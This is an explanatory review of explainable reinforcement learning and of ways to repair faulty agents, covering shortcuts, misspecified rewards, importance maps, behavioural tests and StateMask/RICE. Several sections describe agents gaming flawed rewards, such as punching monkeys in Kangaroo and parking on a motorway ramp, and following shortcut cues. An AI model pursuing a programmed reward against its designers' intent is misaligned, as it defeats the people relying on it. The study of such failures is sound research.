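# Correcting the errors of trained agents: explanation after training versus inherently legible agents

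## Trained agents, their errors and what counts as a repair

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Some agents score well for the wrong reasons and fail when circumstances change. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to show why an agent acts as it does. It is less clear whether their explanations help people repair a faulty agent or only show what is wrong with it. A related question is whether an agent is easier to repair when people can read its inner workings from the start.

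In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) argue that human experts can't inspect an agent and correct its mistakes when its neural networks are opaque. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, an overlapping group (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) wants the field to go beyond explaining opaque agents and build readable ones. But they grant that explanations of opaque models have already helped people detect and correct many misaligned behaviours. The dispute is therefore mainly about how often explanation leads to a fix, and how much sound behaviour the fix destroys.

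### How an agent learns, and why its policy is hard to read

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives information about its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The action leads to a new state and a reward. The agent picks actions by a rule called its policy, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

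A hypothetical example is a delivery cart in a factory with barriers at the crossings. The state is a camera image, and the actions are "drive on" and "stop". The cart earns 1 point for each crossing it clears and loses 10 for each barrier it hits. Its policy starts out close to random. Training runs the cart through thousands of crossings and adjusts the policy so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Most algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where γ is slightly below 1.

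In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the units before it and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The cart's network might have a million weights, and no single weight has to represent "barrier", so a person could read every weight and still not know what the cart reacts to.

Changing the weights by hand is no easier. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives an example with one input and three hidden units. Doubling a single weight changes the slope of the output over one range of inputs and widens that range from between 1 and 2 to between 0.5 and 2. The edit therefore also affects inputs between 0.5 and 1, which a different part of the network used to handle. Nobody can follow such effects by eye in a network of realistic size.

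### Explaining an agent, or building one that people can read

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the agent unchanged. One example is an importance map (or saliency map), which marks the parts of the input that most affect a decision. An inherently legible agent makes its decisions using something people can read, such as a short program, a decision tree or a rule over named concepts. *TREX* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the two approaches post-hoc and intrinsic. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, notes that the wider field has no agreed way of classifying its methods.

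The same technique can be used to explain an agent after training or to produce an inherently legible one. An algorithm called VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, list it among their explanation methods, where the network still picks the actions and the tree describes it. Delfosse and colleagues also use VIPER, but they let the tree pick the actions. This difference determines how far a reader can trust the tree as an explanation. *ReShap* (2026) points out that the explanation matches the behaviour by design when the tree is itself the policy. If the tree describes another policy, someone has to check the match by experiment.

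Legibility comes in degrees. Kohler and colleagues warn that trees imitating neural networks often need so many nodes that people struggle to understand them. The same researchers know of no accepted measure of readability for reinforcement learning. One candidate from general machine learning is "simulatability", the time a person needs to work out a model's output by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) observes that explainability research has mainly covered lightweight agents for conventional decision tasks and has left aside language models trained as agents.

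Robotics researchers use "legible" in a different sense, for behaviour that reveals an agent's intention to an observer. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, call a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from the other policies the agent might be following. On a small grid with three possible goals in the corners, their agent leaves its usual path for one that makes its destination clear early on. This kind of legibility does not require readable internals, and they also apply their method to an agent that runs on a neural network.

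### Three kinds of error

A cart that misbehaves at crossings may do so for quite different reasons, and the reason determines which repairs can work.

A trained agent may be bad at its task, as measured by its own reward, which is a competence error. Such errors are hard to correct in the Atari game *Skiing*. The standard deep agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained averaged about −23,000 points, below random play (about −17,100) and far below their human reference score (about −4,300). The game penalizes elapsed time at every step but scores the gates only at the end of the run, so the agent has trouble connecting a turn with its eventual reward. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, the setting in that experiment, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its value, compared with 90% at γ = 0.9999.

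*Agent57* (2020) reports an agent that could choose discount factors up to 0.9999 and passed the human benchmark on *Skiing* after 78 billion frames of play. Delfosse's agent was trained for 20 million frames. An older algorithm, R2D2, also beat the human baseline once it used the higher discount factor. The game's reward already favoured good skiing, so longer training with better settings was enough, and the reward did not have to be rewritten.

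A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right action in training but fails when conditions change. Suppose a warning lamp lights up whenever a barrier in the factory comes down. The rules "stop if the barrier is down" and "stop if the lamp is lit" then pick the same action at every crossing in training and earn the same reward, so more training at those crossings cannot favour one over the other. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data and behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random weights it starts from.

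Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced such errors on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the platform game CoinRun, they trained an agent on levels where the rewarded coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. (An agent for the video game *Pong* that tracks the opponent's paddle instead of the ball makes the same sort of error.) Agents became much better at going for the coin when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. More levels of the original design would not have helped. But slightly weakening the link between cue and reward is not always enough. In a maze where the goal moved around within a region near one corner, agents kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large.

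In a wrong-reward error, the agent's behaviour earns the programmed reward but is not what the designer wanted. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, a mother is meant to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more reward, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated motorway ramp where the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, while those with larger networks parked on the ramp, which kept the motorway fast but left their own passengers stuck.

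When the reward is flawed, further training doesn't correct the error and can make it worse. On the Atari game *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues trained an agent with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement. The intended reward at first rose with the programmed one, then fell as training continued. Five of the nine flawed rewards they tested led to a drop in the intended reward. Someone has to change the reward and train the agent again, and the new reward may also be flawed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that, in an insulin-dosing task, a policy trained on a repaired reward got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair process.

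The score gives a rough way to tell these kinds of error apart. A competence error shows up as a low score, often already in training. A shortcut leaves the training score high, but the score drops sharply once the cue stops working. With a wrong reward, the score can stay high throughout, and only someone who looks at the behaviour or measures what the designer cared about will notice the error. Mistaking one kind for another can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead using a model of the world and a faulty model of reward. Improving its model of the world would make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

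### Diagnosis, correction and selective repair

Diagnosis means finding that an agent makes an error and what in the agent or its training causes it. A correction is a change after which the agent no longer makes the error. Either can happen without the other. Rachum and colleagues, who are planning a benchmark in which a coding agent repairs deliberately broken agents, expect that even a coder who is told the fault will not always restore full performance, because building a fix can be harder than finding the cause. A team may also retrain an agent on more varied data and remove a shortcut that it never identified. A successful repair therefore does not prove that an explanation of the error helped.

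A selective repair removes the target error and leaves the agent's other behaviour intact. Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that retraining a network can introduce new faults, and that fine-tuning it on a small set of failures carries a high risk of "drawdown", their word for losing what the network had already learned. *AeroRSI* (2026), a study of flying agents that follow language instructions, explains that repairs often consist of turns, so a policy trained only on repairs picks up the habit of turning and drifts off course where it used to fly correctly.

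One safeguard is to stay close to the original policy. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair a trained policy with a safety controller that overrides it when danger is imminent. They then look for a new policy that the controller rarely needs to override and that deviates as little as possible from the old one. This is sensible when the old policy was mostly sound, but less so when it relied on a shortcut. A cart that relies on the lamp does the right thing at most crossings for a bad reason, and the smallest change that fixes the known failures may leave that reason in place. A larger change does off-target damage only if sound behaviour is lost.

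### Four measurements of a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur require a repair to fix the known failures, carry over to similar inputs, leave dissimilar inputs alone and be efficient. A somewhat broader version of their list also fits agents. It covers the change in the target error, the change in everything else, performance under altered conditions, and the resources the repair needs. These resources include computing time and human labour, which depend particularly on whether the agent has to be retrained, and access to the original training data, which is often no longer available.

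*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a case study of a compressed robot policy, cautions that a policy can match its reference on one metric without being repaired. So besides counting successes, the study added a constant error to the robot's commands and confirmed that the repaired policy deteriorated in much the same way as the full-size policy it was meant to copy.

Testing under altered conditions matters most for shortcuts, which otherwise go undetected. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games to make them easier, since a lower score on a harder game would prove little. In a game about crossing a road, for example, they stopped all the cars. Human players improved on 13 of 15 altered games, while IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of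 them. Agents that work with named objects instead of raw pixels generally held up better, but their performance still dropped notably, so legible agents need this test too.

The cart example shows how the measurements can disagree. Suppose the lamp fails 100 times in 10,000 crossings while the barrier is down. The original policy relies on the lamp and hits the barrier in 95 of those cases. Engineers try two repairs. In the first, they train the policy further on recordings of failed lamps, in all of which the right action is to stop. In the second, they mask the lamp in the camera picture and train a new policy from scratch. They also test each policy in another hall, where the barriers are yellow instead of red.

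| | Original policy | Further training on failures | Lamp masked, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at 100 closed barriers with a failed lamp | 95 | 2 | 10 |
| Errors at the 9,900 other crossings | 99 | 594 | 119 |
| Errors at 100 closed yellow barriers with a failed lamp | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| Training time | none | 1 hour | 30 hours |

Further training leaves fewer target errors than masking the lamp, 2 against 10. But it also makes the cart stop at hundreds of open barriers, and total errors over the 10,000 crossings rise from 194 to 596. The retrained cart's poor result in the other hall suggests that it now relies on a different shortcut, red paint. Masking the lamp reduces total errors to 129 and works better with yellow barriers, but training takes thirty times as long.

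None of these figures measures how much an explanation helped. An importance map may have led the engineers to the lamp, but they might have suspected it anyway after the first few collisions. Measuring the map's contribution would require a no-explanation baseline, in which equally capable engineers attempt the repair with the same tools and time but without the map. Rachum and colleagues include this comparison in their planned repair score.

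## What explanations after training detect and what they miss

When an importance map highlights a warning lamp, the error is easy to spot because the cart should clearly react to the barrier instead. The map helps much less when the misleading cue is something a good player would also look at, as happened in the video game *Pong*.

### The opponent's paddle

In *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores when the opponent misses the ball. The first to reach 21 points wins, so the final point difference ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained standard deep agents that won by about 16 points on average. They also trained agents called SCoBots, which choose actions based on named objects and relations. These won by about 17, so the scores gave no reason to suspect an error.

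The researchers found the error because SCoBots act through a decision tree. When they followed the tree's path at one moment of play, they saw that the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball. They found the reason in the opponent's program, which makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The heights of the ball and the opponent had a Pearson correlation of 99.6% (Spearman 99.5%, Kendall 96.4%), so in ordinary play, lining up with the opponent is almost as good as lining up with the ball.

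Delfosse and colleagues suspect that the paddle was also the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen. This guess fits deep agents better than SCoBots, because the SCoBots received object positions from the game's memory.

To check their reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents dropped to the level of random play. So the legible SCoBots had learned a shortcut just as damaging as the deep agents' error, but a person could read the shortcut in the tree.

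The deep agents' importance maps had not revealed this problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for a good player, who watches the ball to know where to go and the opponent to know where to aim. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height can produce the same map.

The invisible opponent is not a perfect test of the deep agents. It creates a picture that they never saw in training, and a network may fail on a strange picture for reasons that have nothing to do with a shortcut. A second altered game, LazyEnemy, is fairer. The opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so its position stops giving away the ball's height just when the agent needs it. Blüml and colleagues ran this version on six deep agents and on human novices:

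| Player | Ordinary *Pong* | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human novices | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

Five of the six agents collapsed, so the shortcut is the most plausible explanation for them too. IMPALA lost only three points, so training on *Pong* doesn't always produce an agent that depends on the opponent this way. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's training method may explain its general robustness, but they did not isolate the cause.

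After reading the tree, someone still had to work out why the opponent's paddle was such a good cue. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a medical case with the same difficulty. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needed treatment, those patients would have received less of it. Someone who saw the rule but didn't know how hospitals had treated these patients could still miss the problem.

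### How an importance map is made

An importance map records how much a network's output changes when part of its input changes. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of scores that the network gives to the available actions when it sees picture *x*. Blur one small region *i* to get a slightly different picture, *x*ᵢ, and run the network again. The importance of the region is the size of the difference:

*S*ᵢ = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)‖

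Repeating this for every region gives each one a number, which a program turns into a colour. Suppose the factory cart scores "stop" at 4 and "drive on" at 1. Blurring the lamp changes the scores to 1 and 3, so the lamp's importance is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Blurring a patch of wall changes the scores only to 3.9 and 1.1, which gives an importance of about 0.14. The map therefore shows the lamp as a bright area against a dark wall.

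Other methods change the input differently. One uses calculus to find the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. Another paints out whole objects in the background colour and measures the change in the agent's estimate of future reward. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that such changes produce pictures the game could never generate. The network's response to them may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal play.

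There is a more basic limit, which would remain even if the blurring were perfect. The map gives the effect of each part of the input but not the rule that combines the parts. Take a crossing where the barrier is down and the lamp is lit, and assume that blurring an object makes the cart act as if it were absent. Four different rules all make the cart stop here:

| The cart's rule | What the map marks | What happens if the barrier is down and the lamp has failed |
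|---|---|---|
| Stop if the barrier is down | Barrier | Stops |
| Stop if the lamp is lit | Lamp | Hits the barrier |
| Stop only if both hold | Barrier and lamp | Hits the barrier |
| Stop if either holds | Neither | Stops |

The map for the cart that needs both cues looks reassuring because it clearly marks the barrier, but the cart crashes when the lamp fails. The cart that needs only one cue stops safely, yet its map is blank because it can still respond to either cue when the other is blurred. More careful methods could blur several objects at once, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

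A map also describes only one picture. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. People who want to know how an agent behaves over a whole game therefore have to infer the pattern from many maps themselves, which causes many problems.

### Testing the maps by changing the game

Atrey and colleagues first looked at how other researchers used importance maps. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, containing 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also proposed what the agent had learned, but only three claims came with additional experimental evidence, which in one case was just more maps from further runs of the game. Some claims would have been hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an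 enemy.

To fix this, they wrote each claim in a form that an experiment could contradict. Each claim took the form "if these objects are bright on the map, the agent has learned this representation and therefore behaves in this way." They then changed the objects in the game and observed how the map and the agent's play changed. This required Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Moving a brick, unlike blurring a patch of the image, produces a picture that could occur in the game.

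In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall and send the ball through it, and saliency maps light up around the tunnel. The brightness depends heavily on where the tunnel is, which is evidence against the popular claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter in some positions and fainter in others, and moving the ball and paddle to the other side as well didn't restore the pattern.

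In *Amidar*, a maze game, the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers tried four changes to the score: resetting it now and then, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the score stayed about equally bright on the maps. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps had therefore identified something that affected the agent, which a developer could have investigated, but they didn't show which changes to the score would do harm.

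The last claim, based on watching the maps, was that *Amidar* agents notice enemies when they come close. The measurements did not support it. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, depending on the enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was close to zero for all five.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that importance maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but not for explaining it. A map may suggest what to test, but it can't replace the test. Their experiments cover only one training algorithm and two games, a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The experiments are also clearer evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. If an agent handles tunnels on the right differently from tunnels on the left, a faithful method should produce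 different maps for the two. The experiment refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it doesn't show whether the map was wrong.

### When explanations helped people find a flaw

Some post-hoc explanations have done considerably better with human users. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) used pictures of situations in which the agent would have acted differently, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. For example, when an agent playing *Space Invaders* moves left and shoots, the method produces a nearly identical picture with one enemy missing, in which the agent would move right. A person can compare the two pictures for a hint about what the choice depends on.

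To make such pictures, the researchers trained several more networks after the agent was finished. An encoder compresses the game picture, and another network predicts the agent's action from the compressed version. The encoder is trained to make these predictions fail, so it drops whatever determines the action. A generator then rebuilds the picture from the compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual picture, the method shifts the agent's internal representation towards another action and gives the generator the new probabilities. The results can show impossible game states, such as a picture from *Seaquest*, a submarine game, that contained two copies of the player's submarine.

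The user study needed an agent with a flaw that people could not spot by watching it. Such an agent was hard to make. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half. One that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers, and blocking the agent's view of the barriers had no effect because it learned where they were. Olson and colleagues eventually hid the agent's own ship from it. After 160 million game steps of training, this agent scored almost as well as a normal one.

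Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunction and asked which it was and what it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. The participants then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a tally of their notes, they answered the original questions again. Half the participants saw the generated pictures, and the other half saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently, chosen from 25 million frames.

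According to Rachum and colleagues, identification of the flaw rose from 57% to 90% with the generated pictures. Olson and colleagues report that these pictures also worked better than the real frames. This comparison matters because people's answers might have improved whatever pictures they saw, since they answered the same questions twice with a tally in between.

The experiment is good evidence that a post-hoc explanation can reveal a flaw that does not show in the agent's score or visible behaviour. The task was still easier than ordinary debugging. The participants knew that exactly one of two agents was faulty, and they chose from only four possible causes. The researchers also adjusted the generator for the flawed agent so that its pictures would show visible changes, which may have made the two agents easier to tell apart. The participants did not have to repair the agent either.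 The repair would be fairly obvious in this case (let the agent see its ship and train it again), but someone who learned that a *Pong* agent attends to the opponent's paddle would not necessarily know what to do next.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explain an agent's behavior with a program that searches its history for notable moments and assembles short video clips of them. According to Olson and colleagues, the program selects moments by how frequent, uncertain, predictable or contradictory they are. For the user study, the researchers built agents with known deficits to play *Frogger*, a game about crossing a road and a river, and asked participants to judge them. People needed clips that covered a variety of these aspects to recognize what an agent could and could not do, and when it might need adjusting. Clips of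 only an agent's most impressive moments could easily give the wrong idea of its abilities.

Unlike an importance map, a video summary shows only an agent's behavior. It can show that an agent never crosses the river, but not what in the agent's network causes this. That may be enough to correct a competence error, since the remedy could be more practice at rivers. A summary would be little help with a shortcut in *Pong*, because clips of ordinary play would show the agent returning the ball well.

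How well an explanation works also depends on what people use it for. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, found that how useful people perceived different explanations to be depended on whether the task was to predict an agent's behaviour or to understand it. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction task. They cite earlier work in which people who used explanations to predict an agent's next action sometimes did worse than chance, because successful agents can play in ways that humans find unintuitive. Finding a flaw is closer to what a developer needs than predicting the next action. But Rachum and colleagues note that none of these user studies compared explanation methods directly on a controlled set of faults, so it is hard to say which method a developer should use.

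### The argument that explanation cannot support correction

The case against post-hoc explanation is stronger than a list of misleading maps. Lipton and Delfosse and colleagues between them supply most of its parts, though Lipton writes mainly about models that make predictions from fixed data and doesn't draw the full conclusion. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate process, so it may not match what produces the agent's decisions.
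2. Even a faithful explanation may be too coarse to distinguish a sound rule from a shortcut.
3. Even a precise explanation leaves the agent as it was and gives people no handle for changing it.
4. An inherently legible agent avoids these problems.
5. Therefore, people who want to correct agents should build legible ones instead of explaining opaque ones.

There is good reason to worry that explanations produced after training are unfaithful to the agent. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the actions and another learned to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. The descriptions could sound plausible without being true of the agent. Olson and colleagues cite a finding that some importance maps stayed the same after researchers randomized the network's weights, so those maps can't have depended on what the network had learned. Heinrich and colleagues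 also found problems with the faithfulness of causal explanations for reinforcement learning agents.

An explanation that may be unfaithful can still be useful, because people can check it. If a map highlights the score in *Amidar*, a developer can change the score and see whether the agent's behavior changes. A wrong lead wastes time, but it prevents a repair only if someone acts on it without testing it. Lipton himself allows that an explanation can be informative without revealing how a model works, as when a diagnostic system shows a doctor similar cases.

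Coarseness is a separate problem, and the *Pong* maps are the best example. Delfosse and colleagues say their results cast doubt on both the faithfulness and the granularity of such maps. The evidence is much stronger for poor granularity than for unfaithfulness. The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, since the agent failed without it. The map also marked the ball, but hiding the opponent cannot show whether that was a mistake, because an agent might use the paddle to judge the ball's height and the ball itself to time its movements.

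Importance maps are coarse, but other explanations made after training need not be. Delfosse and colleagues exposed the shortcut with a decision tree, which they derived from a small neural network using VIPER. If they had kept the network as the agent's policy, the same tree would have been a post-hoc explanation, and it would still have contained the comparison between the paddles. The error was readable because the tree used named relations between objects. Relying on such names is difficult for agents that work from pixels, because someone has to supply the names before a tree can use them.

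Lipton discusses the lack of a way to make corrections in connection with proposed European rules that would let people contest algorithms' decisions. For that purpose, he argues, an explanation should make claims that could turn out to be false, and there should be some way to change the decision if they do. He found that little published work on interpretability addressed this. An importance map doesn't meet the second condition, because a person can't adjust the map to make the agent look at the ball.

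Yet people can correct an agent without touching its inner workings. They can change its training data (as with the coin in CoinRun), its reward or what it observes. Even the SCoBots' repair in *Pong* just removed the opponent from the list of objects they received, and a developer could similarly paint the opponent out of the images a deep agent receives and retrain it. The main objection is the time that retraining takes. Delfosse and colleagues took about 11 hours to train a deep agent on *Pong*. That is bearable for an arcade game, but the time needed for a much larger system would not be. Retraining could also damage behaviour that didn't need correcting.

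The claim that legible agents avoid these problems is the weakest step in the argument. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Legibility also depends on the inputs, since a short rule about a meaningless quantity explains little. The SCoBots' tree also did not stop them from learning the shortcut.

So the argument succeeds against relying on importance maps alone, but it doesn't show that explanation after training is useless for repair. A sufficiently detailed explanation can guide a change to the training. Only a comparison of actual repairs can show whether this gives a better result or takes less effort than editing a legible agent.

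### Finding errors by testing behaviour

People can also look for errors without any explanation, by changing the environment and watching what the agent does. Blüml and colleagues think this is the only way to demonstrate a shortcut explicitly in opaque agents. Their tool, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the tool alters the memory of the running game. In the LazyEnemy variation, for instance, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the tool resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still.

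The main experiment covered 17 games. The appendix lists 32 variations, although the main text also gives the number as 30. Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered games than on the originals. SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20%, and the versions that act through decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the comparison with humans.

The most informative variations change one thing that should not matter. In *Boxing*, painting the player's figure red cut the PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, while an agent given a simplified picture of the objects fell from 94 to 80. In *Riverraid*, changing the colours cut the PPO agent's score from about 16,000 to under 400, while the object-based agent went from 7,948 to 7,638. Because only the colour changed, these results identify the cause fairly well. They also help explain why agents that work with named objects did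 better, since an object's position does not depend on its colour.

Changes to the gameplay are harder to interpret. One variation of *Kangaroo* removes the monkeys and their coconuts, leaving the mother free to climb to her joey. The PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while human players improved from 460 to 2,431. The agent may have learned only to punch, which would be the game's wrong-reward error again. It may instead have used the monkeys as a cue for where to go, or failed because the screen was unfamiliar. Each of these causes would need a different repair, but the score can't be used to tell them apart.

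For the comparison with humans, 160 people completed the study, and the researchers kept 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. (The main text also says 134, but the appendix explains how they arrived at 128.) Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. This order somewhat favours the humans, because they had more practice by the time they reached the altered game and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents could not learn anything new. But it can't explain why the agents got so much worse.

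The percentages also need careful reading. Blüml and colleagues measure the change in a player's lead over random play, relative to the lead's original size. In LazyEnemy, random play scored −20.6, and the human novices went from −15.2 to −12.2. Their lead grew from 5.4 to 8.4 points, an improvement of 55%, but they were still losing badly. IMPALA was still winning, although its lead shrank by 10%. As the researchers point out, the measure indicates how well a player copes with the change and reveals little about who plays better.

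The bigger problem with behavioural testing is knowing what to change. An agent might depend on any of a game's many features, and a test covers only those that someone thought of. People had been training agents on *Pong* for years before a decision tree led Delfosse and colleagues to try hiding the opponent, even though freezing it seems an obvious test now. Importance maps had marked the opponent's paddle all along and could have prompted the same test if anyone had found that suspicious.

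## Further training aimed by an explanation

Once people know where an agent goes wrong, they can train it more in those situations. Ordinary training does this slowly. If the factory cart starts every run at the gate, it may drive down empty corridors for hundreds of steps before reaching the one crossing where it needs practice. An explanation that identifies the important moments could let training start there instead.

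StateMask and RICE, two methods from largely the same group of researchers, use an explanation to direct further training automatically, so nobody has to read the explanation. They make a good test case because RICE includes a control that measures what the explanation added.

### Finding the steps that matter

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies important points in time, whereas importance maps mark parts of a picture. It treats a step as important if acting at random there would change the final reward. In *Pong*, the agent can move more or less freely while the ball flies towards the opponent, but a random move just before the ball comes back can lose the point.

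To find such steps, the researchers train a second network, called a mask. At each step *t*, the agent proposes its usual action *a*ₜ, and the mask outputs a number *m*ₜ, which is either 0 or 1. The game then carries out this action:

- *a*ₜ if *m*ₜ = 0
- a random action if *m*ₜ = 1

StateMask trains a mask to "blind" the agent at some steps while keeping the total reward close to what the agent normally earns. The mask must blind the agent at a minimum share of steps, because a mask that never did so would preserve the reward but reveal nothing. The steps where the trained mask does not blind the agent count as critical. This method does not change the agent or require access to its weights. Over ten games, masking changed the total reward by about 5% on average.

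Other methods estimate the importance of each step from recorded games. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that such methods depend on the quality of the recordings and have trouble with states missing from them. A mask avoids this problem by learning while the game runs. The StateMask researchers also tested the mask by making agents act randomly during the stretch of play it rated most critical. The reward changed more than it did when three rival methods chose the stretch.

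Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the mask's training. They assume that a random action is never better, on average, than following the agent's policy. Blinding the agent can then only lower the reward, so the mask can simply maximize the game's reward *R* plus a small bonus *α* for every step at which it blinds the agent:

*R*′ = *R* + *α* · *m*ₜ

Suppose *α* is 0.01. On an empty stretch of corridor, the cart loses no points by acting randomly, so the mask gains 0.01 by blinding it. At a closed barrier, a random choice between "drive on" and "stop" leads to a crash half the time. Each crash loses 10 points, so blinding the cart there loses 5 points on average and gains only 0.01. The mask therefore learns not to blind the cart at barriers. This simpler design took about 17% less time to train than the original.

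The assumption is reasonable for a good agent in most situations, but it can fail where the agent needs repair. For example, a cart that relies on the warning lamp always crashes at a closed barrier if the lamp has failed, whereas a random action would save it half the time. Randomizing the cart's action therefore yields more reward, so the mask marks this crossing as unimportant. The mask finds steps where the agent's choice beats a random one, which are not necessarily the steps where it makes mistakes.

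The mask can still identify a mistake in practice. In one of RICE's driving examples, a car crossed two lanes into the path of another car and crashed. The mask marked the lane change, and after further training the car got through by a different route.

StateMask's results illustrate that a step can be important without being a mistake. When the researchers attacked the *Pong* agent at 10% of its steps, chosen by the mask, its winning rate fell by 85 percentage points. When they trained the agent further from the critical steps, its winning rate rose by only 1.9 points. Gains in three other games ranged from 0.5 to 2.4 points. The agents may have had little room to improve, but knowing which steps matter was much more useful for attacking them than for improving them. The RICE researchers acknowledge part of this problem when they note that an agent may already act perfectly at a critical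 step, in which case restarting there teaches it very little.

### Restarting from those steps

RICE uses the mask to decide where training should begin. For some training runs, it plays the game with the original policy, finds the most critical state in that game and resets the simulator to it. Other runs begin at the usual starting point. The mixture of starting states is

*μ*(*s*) = *β* · *d*(*s*) + (1 − *β*) · *ρ*(*s*)

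Here *d* is the distribution of critical states, *ρ* is the usual distribution of starting states, and *β* is the share of runs that begin at a critical state. With *β* = 0.25, the cart would begin 250 of every 1,000 runs at a critical crossing and the rest at the gate. Shares of 0.25 and 0.5 generally worked best.

The agent then trains as usual, with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RICE measures unfamiliarity with two extra networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first one's output. Its predictions are poor in states that the agent has rarely visited, so RICE turns the prediction error into a bonus:

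*R*′ = *R* + *λ* · ‖*f*(*s*′) − *f̂*(*s*′)‖²

Here *f* is the fixed network, *f̂* is the network that learns, *s*′ is the new state and *λ* sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as states become familiar. It is there because an agent may have settled into a habit that is better than any similar one but far from the best, and more practice alone might never break it.

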